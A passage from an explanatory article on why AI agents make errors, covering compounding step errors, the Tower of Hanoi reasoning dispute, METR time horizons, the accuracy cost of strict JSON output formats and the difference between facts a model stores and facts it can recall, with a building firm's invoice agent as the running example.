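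A firm that pays suppliers based on the agent's output would want a success rate much higher than 50%. To succeed 95% of the time, an agent with 99% accuracy per step is limited to tasks of only 5 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy to tasks of 51 steps.

Like pⁿ, the formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption is quite true of real agents. The real horizon is shorter than the formula predicts if accuracy declines as the task goes on, and longer if the agent notices and repairs some of its errors.

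### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps rows of red and blue checkers. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

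Shojaee and colleagues gave the models up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt at a puzzle. The models had to write out the full list of moves, which a program checked. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both scored close to zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning than on slightly easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

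Some critics replied that the models had run out of tokens. This must be right for very large puzzles, since the solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves and a limit of 64,000 tokens would leave fewer than two tokens per move. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse starts at a size where the token limit is not a problem. The solution for eight disks has 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

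Another objection, made in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so a score of zero on them was meaningless. A three-person boat is too small for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases too. The mistake did not cause the collapse, because the models had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

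The objection that bears most on slips is that a long solution is not the same as a difficult one. As *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues, each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a trivial rule, however many moves there are. The same models could write a short program that solves 15 disks, so they evidently knew the method. The horizon formula shows how a model that knows the method could still collapse:

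| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99% accuracy per move | Chance of no error at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so success drops sharply as disks are added, even though accuracy per move stays the same. On a chart, these figures would look much like a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

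Shojaee and colleagues replied that random errors were not the main cause. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With ordinary random sampling it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsing at nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause but not slips, because a model can still make occasional, if more predictable, errors at temperature zero.

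Other results are evidence against a constant rate of slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12 disks. If its accuracy per move were the same in both puzzles, the first error would come at about the same point on average. The drop in written reasoning near the collapse is also unexplained. Perhaps the models worked less carefully when the list of moves was very long.

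Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models did no better in the Tower of Hanoi or in the less familiar Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues think the models already knew the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but made mistakes in executing it. If so, supplying the plan should make no difference. The two groups largely agree about what happened in these puzzles but disagree about whether carrying out a known procedure counts as reasoning.

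River Crossing is better evidence of a reasoning limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed the 11-move River Crossing, often producing valid moves only up to the fourth. Slips alone would reduce success below 5% over 11 moves only if accuracy per move were under about 76%, which is hard to reconcile with nearly perfect play over 31 moves in the other puzzle. The model probably could not find a valid sequence of crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples in training. The objections do not refute this part of their argument, but it concerns models from early 2025 and is weak evidence about where today's models would fail.

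### A running sum with the plan supplied

To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user gives one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

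The first experiment tested Qwen3 models and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, a difference that a single-step test would have missed because most of the models were equally good at one step.

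When Sinha and colleagues tested only the lookups, or only the addition of two numbers, the models remained almost perfect over many turns. Keeping a running total from numbers supplied directly was harder, and combining it with lookups was harder still. The models seem to struggle with keeping track of the total while they do something else. Few errors came from badly formatted replies, except with Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote a whole sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" in the space for the answer, apparently to work through the addition.

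A constant error rate does not fit these results either, because models that were nearly perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues asked whether the length of the conversation alone made the task harder, or whether the model's earlier mistakes influenced its later replies. To separate the two causes, they replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The conversation was the same length each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

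Both causes were real. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, showed almost none of this decline. But the more errors the history contained, the lower accuracy was at turn 100, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

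Lee's study of tool use, described in the previous section, similarly found that an unusual tool call was more likely after an earlier one. Lee observed only a correlation, whereas Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors themselves and so showed that errors cause further errors, at least in this simple task. They also examined published records of failed agents and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. These figures rest on their reading of other researchers' notes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it cannot find a better approach.

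Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The other possible reason is that the software removes old reasoning from the conversation, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Writing out steps was not enough, since Gemma 3 models that were only told to reason step by step still copied the pattern of errors.

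Other remedies helped less. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and contained new mistakes. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly. Deleting older turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, whereas an agent that fixes software may need something it read an hour ago.

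Finally, Sinha and colleagues let the models reason, gave them a whole list of words in one turn, and measured the longest list each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, Claude 4 Sonnet made about one uncorrected error in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 one in almost 10,000. At those rates, a test of a few dozen steps would usually show no errors from either model.

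These results are for 2025 models on an artificial sum, and Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on it is not sufficient for real work. But the results do establish that a model can have the correct plan, be able to carry out each step, and still fail because the task is long.

### Tasks that take people hours

Agents can finish projects that take people many hours, which may seem surprising if errors accumulate so quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about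 every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the agent works for 16 hours or performs a fixed number of steps. METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the running sum would not count as a long task. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem.

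In that kind of work, an agent can recover from many errors. If it writes a faulty line of code, it can run the program, read the error message and fix the line. Suppose an agent completes half of its projects, each of which takes 1,000 actions. If any error ruined a project, the agent would have to get 99.93% of its actions right. An agent that repairs most of its mistakes could do equally well with much lower accuracy. Agents can therefore succeed at long software tasks even if they slip often. The invoice agent is in a worse position because it gets no sign that it has skipped an invoice.

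METR's repeated runs also give some evidence about how many failures are slips. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% would give the same result all six times. Task length therefore explains only part of the outcome. Slips plausibly explain the mixed third. GPT-5 apparently could not do the tasks it always failed, but the cause could be missing knowledge, a faulty task or a reasoning limit.

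Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. If tasks consisted of equally difficult steps and people took the same time for each, difficulty should rise throughout. The exact time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

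Models do less well when the result needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since every attempt at test design failed, the models probably lacked something the task required rather than slipping in execution, although the verdict also depends on what METR's staff consider useful.

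In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This does not refute METR's measurements, because the comparison uses extrapolations and involves different kinds of work. But it is a good reason not to expect an agent with a 16-hour horizon to do 16 hours of any work a firm needs.

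### Telling a reasoning limit from an execution limit

The most direct experiment is to give the model a correct plan without changing the task's length. If the model succeeds, its problem was finding the plan. If it still fails, it either can't execute the plan or can't understand it. In the running-sum task, models carried out the first step almost perfectly, which helps rule out misunderstanding. Shojaee and colleagues supplied plans for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and both results suggest that execution was the problem. The same experiment with River Crossing would be more informative, because the models seemed not to know what to do in that puzzle.

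A second experiment makes the task longer without making any step harder. If slips are the cause, success should fall roughly as pⁿ, or faster if the model conditions on its own errors, in which case replacing its history with a correct one should restore some of the lost accuracy. A reasoning limit would produce failures at the same kind of step in short and long tasks, and a correct history would not help. Some models will show both patterns, for example by failing less often when given a plan but still getting worse as the task gets longer.

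The building firm could run the second experiment with batches of 30, 60 and 120 invoices. An agent that reads 99% of invoices correctly should get about 74%, 55% and 30% of the batches right, and it should skip or misread different invoices each time. Smaller batches would then make each total more reliable. If the agent instead charges VAT on the same five building jobs in every run, the length of the batch isn't causing the errors, and smaller batches will only spread them over more files.

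## Does a strict output format make a model less accurate?

The invoice agent's output can break the schema, for example by giving the total as the text "£55,112.00" instead of a number, or it can fit the schema but give the wrong total, such as 57912.00. A parser, which reads the output and checks its form, catches only the first error. Software can now prevent almost all output that breaks the schema, but researchers disagree about whether doing so leads to more wrong answers that fit it.

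### Valid output with the wrong contents

Well-formed output is now easy to get. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested models on turning text, images and audio into JSON records. Nearly all of them produced valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that take orders, with complications such as allergies and unavailable items. With the schema enforced, every output from GPT-OSS 120B and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B was valid, but GPT-OSS handled 81.3% of the orders correctly while Gemma handled 2.0%.

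Tool calls can also be valid without being correct. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, enforced a schema on models' tool calls. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, so enforcement changed nothing for them, and about 45% of their calls were still wrong.

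A parser therefore misses most of the errors that matter. But these results don't show that the format caused the errors, since a model that mishears a recording would also get the facts wrong in plain prose. To measure the format's effect, researchers have to give a model the same task with and without the format.

### How constrained decoding works

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. Before picking each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gave an allowed token v the probability p(v), its new probability is

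q(v) = p(v) / Z,

where Z is the total probability that the model had given to allowed tokens. The software then picks the next token using these new probabilities.

Suppose the invoice agent is about to write the total, and its first token will settle which of three values it writes:

| Value | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| "£55,112.00" (right amount, wrong type) | 60% | 0% |
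| 55112.00 (right) | 30% | 75% |
| 53624.00 (wrong) | 10% | 25% |

Here Z is 0.4, so the software divides 30% and 10% by 0.4 to get 75% and 25%. Whether masking helped depends on the grader. A bookkeeper who checks only the amount would count 90% of answers as right before masking and 75% after, a loss of 15 percentage points. An accounting program that rejects text would count 30% before and 75% after, a gain of 45 points.

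Masking can also distort the model's choices, because the software filters only one token at a time. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The format allows all 16 strings that start with 1, but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. Each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and every later digit must then be 0, so it writes 00000 half the time.

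*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as log(1/Z), which is zero when the model would have chosen an allowed token anyway. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) also shows that the distortion is large only when the mask overrides what the model would have written.

### Answering before reasoning

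The order of a schema's fields can also make a model less accurate. Suppose an agent must add three invoices for £1,240, £3,615 and £2,480, and the schema puts the field for the total before the field for the working. The agent must write the first digit of the total before it has written any of the addition, so it lacks the extra computation that written reasoning provides. The thousands digits add up to 6, but the right total is £7,335 because the hundreds carry over. If the agent starts with 6, it cannot go back and change it. It may still reach £7,335 in the working, but the accounting program reads only the total. If the working comes first, the agent can copy the total from a sum it has already written out.

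A strict output format can make a model much less accurate if it leaves no room for reasoning. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o 100 hard competition mathematics problems. It solved 56.3% when it reasoned freely, 17.0% when its JSON output had room only for the answer, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a field for reasoning.

Agents face the same risk whenever they call a tool. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a tool call, its score fell from 60% to 10%. When tool use was optional, it scored 57%, mostly by ignoring the tool. GPT-4o also scored 57%, but it usually wrote out its reasoning and called the tool in the same reply.

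### How the dispute began

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free answers with formatted ones from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy on reasoning tasks was generally lower with stricter formats. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON, than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. In JSON mode, all its replies put the answer before the reasoning.

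Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, fell from 86.5% in plain text to 23.4% when the prompt included a JSON schema. Unreadable output may explain much of this drop, because 60% of the model's JSON replies had parsing errors. But parsing errors can't explain every drop, since Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the last-letter task with almost none. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it limited the model to the permitted answers.

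The company .txt, which has a commercial interest in structured output, disputed the result. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the free and formatted answers came from different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt and used it for both conditions. Llama 3 8B then scored 77% on the last-letter task with constrained decoding, which enforces the format, and 73% without it. That is a difference of six answers on a 150-question test. The rerun is good evidence that the original prompts exaggerated the loss, but weak evidence that enforcing a format improves accuracy.

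### The request and the decoder

The early comparisons often changed the prompt and the decoder together. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two by first requesting a format in the prompt, then keeping the same prompt and enforcing the format in the decoder. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points but raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%.

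Asking for a format can make a model less accurate because it changes how much the model writes. Formatted replies were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases, and right answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But when XML was enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It didn't do this with JSON, so Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output concentrated on JSON.

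Other researchers reached different conclusions about the decoder. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing the format maintained or improved accuracy. Verma found a loss of accuracy that varied greatly between models, and Ray (2026) found large losses in very small models in *The Constraint Tax*. In each row of the table, the researchers first requested JSON and then enforced it.

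| Study | Models and task | Accuracy with JSON requested | Accuracy with JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open models, three reasoning tests | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 42.1% | 71.8% |
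| Ray | Three models under 2 billion parameters, five simple tasks | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray | Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar bookings | 91.5% | 48.0% |

The large gains that Nguyen and colleagues report come mainly from their scoring, which counts unreadable output as wrong. When they requested JSON without enforcing it, Llama 3 8B produced readable JSON only 58.7% of the time, so its 42.1% accuracy means about 72% of its readable answers were right. With JSON enforced, almost all its answers were readable, and again about 72% were right. For Qwen3-8B, the share was about 91% in both cases. Enforcement made many more answers usable, with no sign that it changed the quality of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues searched unreadable replies for the answer, so enforcement could raise scores much less in their study.

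Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning, and the right answer consists of T tokens. If the model would write that answer with probability P, masking changes the probability to

P / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. No Z can exceed 1, so the probability of the right answer cannot fall. The binary strings illustrate this. Before masking, all 32 possible strings have a probability of 1/32. Masking raises 00000 to 1/2 and leaves each valid string that starts with 1 at 1/32, so none of them becomes less likely.

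The proof assumes that the right answer fits the schema and that the grader rejects any answer that doesn't. It also covers only the answer. If the model has to reason inside the JSON, the mask can change its reasoning, which could raise or lower accuracy.

Ray tested five simple tasks with an enforced schema that allowed only the answer. Accuracy on two-step sums fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. Overall accuracy fell by 8.7 points, but by only 1.0 point when Ray counted malformed JSON as a failure.

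The calendar result is harder to explain. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model booked 180 minutes but got every other detail right. With the schema enforced, 102 of its 104 failures had only the duration wrong. The task needed no written reasoning, and the model's JSON had always been valid without enforcement, so the mask should have had little to block. Perhaps the mask imposed a field order or spacing that the model would not otherwise have produced, but Ray's results show only which field was wrong. The 25-point loss Verma reports for Llama-3.1-8B is also unexplained. The model scored 80.5% when asked for JSON without enforcement, so unusable output cannot have been a large problem.

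A strict schema can also help. When Nguyen and colleagues required an answer of exactly four letters on the last-letter task, with free reasoning beforehand, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model had listed the right letters but combined them as "aaday", and the restriction produced the correct "aady". A schema for the invoice agent could similarly rule out a negative total, but not a plausible wrong one.

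### Do format and reasoning compete near a model's limit?

Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's capacity, so a format does harm only when the task is already close to the model's limit. Fan tested this with a long JSON schema, described in the prompt but not enforced, which asked for the known values, the method, each step with a check, and the answer. On GSM8K, which is easy for these models, it changed no model's score by more than 4 points. The results on the 100 hard competition problems were very different:

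| Model | Free reasoning | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's 36-point loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which 49% of its JSON replies reached. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, and the loss shrank to 4.7 points. In Verma's first test, a token limit also cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning and reduced its score with no required format to 27%, although the model normally scores above 90%. Researchers have to rule out such truncation before they attribute a loss to the format.

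GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for competition. None of its replies reached the limit, and raising the limit barely helped. When Fan asked for the same details in ordinary prose, it scored 53.7%, so the longer instructions explain only about 9 of the 28 points lost. The loss also grew as the schema became more complex. In a separate run, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% with free reasoning, 58.3% with a single field for reasoning, 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full schema.

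Sonnet's immunity to the long schema is less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan later repeated a test of that schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, but the schema may also sometimes make Sonnet less accurate.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the American competition AIME. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, but this difference of seven problems is not statistically significant (p = 0.092). A model that solves 96% of the problems is hardly at the limit of its ability, so even a real loss of this size would not clearly support Fan's explanation.

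The results of Lee and colleagues count against the simplest version of the idea that formats do more harm when a task is closer to the model's limit. Averaged over their six open models, formats lowered mathematics scores by about 7 points, from a range of 67% to 91% without a format. Science scores fell by only about 4 points, though they were much lower to begin with, at 23% to 54%. If closeness to the limit were decisive, science scores should have fallen more, except for the weakest model, which was already guessing on those questions. The mathematics problems probably required more written working, so the format had more to disrupt.

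Their results for Haiku also help explain why the studies disagree. Haiku did slightly better on mathematics with a simple JSON schema than without one. In Fan's tests, Haiku also lost no accuracy when the schema had only one reasoning field. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios, and found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was even more resilient. Spare capacity may well protect a model's accuracy, but the length of the schema, the room to work through the problem and the token limit seem to matter at least as much.

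### Reasoning first, formatting second

If accuracy drops because the model is reasoning inside the format, the remedy is to let it work out the answer in ordinary text before writing the JSON. Tam and colleagues did this with two calls, one to answer and one to convert the answer, and most models scored nearly the same as with free text. Models that write a chain of thought before their visible reply get much of the same benefit from a single call.

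Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, describe another method that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that would normally end its reply. The software then applies the mask until the JSON is complete, which adds only 10 to 20 tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* offers a reason why a free draft helps. Once the draft is in the context, the model assigns more probability to tokens that the schema allows, so the mask has less to override.

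Fan's version asked for reasoning and then JSON in one reply. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% with free reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini recovered about 87%. Lee and colleagues made 72 comparisons across models, tasks and formats. Using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of them and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think first improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11.

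These gains may overstate how much the format had reduced accuracy. In the two-call version, the second call included the original task, so the model had another chance to solve it. Several open models scored higher on the science questions than they had with free text alone, so undoing the format's harm cannot explain their whole gain. The second call also roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the model can make a mistake when it converts the answer.

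This fix is fairly easy to check for the invoice agent. The agent would list the amounts, write out the sum and then fill in the JSON, and a program could check that the total in the JSON matches the written sum. The check would still pass if the agent added the amounts wrongly and copied the wrong total into the JSON.

### A comparison that would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would use the same models and questions throughout, with a token limit that almost no reply reaches. It would change one thing at a time:

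| Starting point | Only change | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning and a free answer | Request the answer in JSON | Cost of converting the answer |
| Free reasoning, then a JSON answer | Move the reasoning into a JSON field | Cost of reasoning inside the format |
| Reasoning and answer in requested JSON | Enforce the same JSON | Cost of the decoder |

The researchers should score every reply twice, once for whether the content is right and once for whether a program could use it. They should also use questions that vary in difficulty but need about the same amount of written working. If Fan is right, reasoning inside the format should reduce accuracy more as the questions approach a model's limit. If the loss of accuracy instead depends on how much working the format displaces, it should stay about the same.

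The building firm needs the answer only for its own model and schema. It could run the comparison on invoices whose totals it has already checked, and enforce the schema from the start only if the agent gets at least as many totals right as when it writes out the sum first.

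## Are domain errors missing knowledge, and why do they sound certain?

An invoice agent that charges VAT on everything overpays the firm's suppliers by £2,800, and the error could have any of three causes. The model may never have learned that the customer accounts for the VAT on some building work. It may have learned the rule but not recalled it while reading the invoices. Or it may have recalled the rule and misapplied it, for example by wrongly deciding that a roofing job did not qualify. The output is the same in each case, a wrong total in a valid schema, but the remedy depends on the cause. A reference document can supply a rule the model never learned, and a reminder may be enough if the model failed to recall it, but giving the model the text of the rule may not help if it misapplies rules.

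Whatever caused the error, the agent could have said it was unsure about the VAT. Why it didn't is a separate question, and the best-known explanation concerns how developers train and grade models.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. Their test used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they showed the model the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning first. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task.

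To pass the recall test, the model had to answer four questions without the article, each correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the order of the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, thinking first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Each question needs just one fact, so there is little to work out, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored.

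Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. But it could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and only 63.3% from the least visited. Reversed questions were also harder, unless the model could choose from a list of answers, so models evidently recognise some answers that they cannot produce.

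The definitions somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions, so an occasional lapse counts as a recall failure. The article may also help a model guess a fact it has not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. Still, when the questions followed the order of the article, GPT-5 directly recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored, so the strict definition cannot explain the whole gap.

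Training can improve recall too. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer factual questions without reasoning, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the answers during training. On average, accuracy rose by about 27% of its starting value. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

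To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues had each model answer every question 128 times before training. Training fixed about half of the failures on questions where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6–13% where it had never appeared. With 256 attempts, the untrained model could usually produce the same facts as the trained one, so training seems to have made answers that were already possible more likely, without adding new ones. A model can also get a right answer by luck in 256 attempts, so this is weaker evidence that it had stored the fact than completing an article would be. On SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions that the models almost always got wrong, training brought no meaningful gain.

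### Does this hold for professional knowledge?

Wikipedia is a favourable case, because developers are likely to give it priority in training and its facts are fairly prominent. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on facts from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. Each question had two answers that different sources supported, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's date of birth. The three strongest models gave at least one supported answer 97–98% of the time, but gave both on only about half the questions. This suggests that frontier models have stored many obscure facts too. When a model gives only one answer, it may have stored the other but treated it as wrong.

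Models' performance on professional rules is more uneven. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models can do well on standard bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes and the procedures of lower courts. In medicine, they handle common conditions well and rare diseases badly. Missing knowledge and poor recall explain these gaps equally well, since a model is more likely both to lack a rare fact and to fail to recall one it has learned.

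Professionals also have to apply what they know to a case. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,808 wrong answers that three Korean models gave to questions on Korean culture, school subjects and professional exams. GPT-5.4 classified the errors by cause, using the models' reasoning. On questions that required only recall, 69.8% of the errors came from wrong or missing knowledge and 21.1% from misapplying the right knowledge. On questions that also required judging how a rule applied to a case, the two kinds were about equally common.

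Those questions differed in subject as well as difficulty, so Kim and colleagues wrote 287 new ones that needed the same knowledge as existing questions but made it harder to apply. The share of errors due to misapplication rose from 37.3% to 76.9%. Such errors persisted even when the prompt supplied the knowledge, so supplying it is not always enough. The researchers kept only questions that a weaker model got wrong, so the percentages do not show how often models misapply rules in ordinary work.

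Tax law gives a similar result. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, asked models to work out what people owed and put the relevant US statutes in the prompt, so none of the models lacked the rules. The best score on 35 hard cases was 44.4%, by OpenAI's o3, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Some of the failures may have come from faulty calculations or programs rather than misread law.

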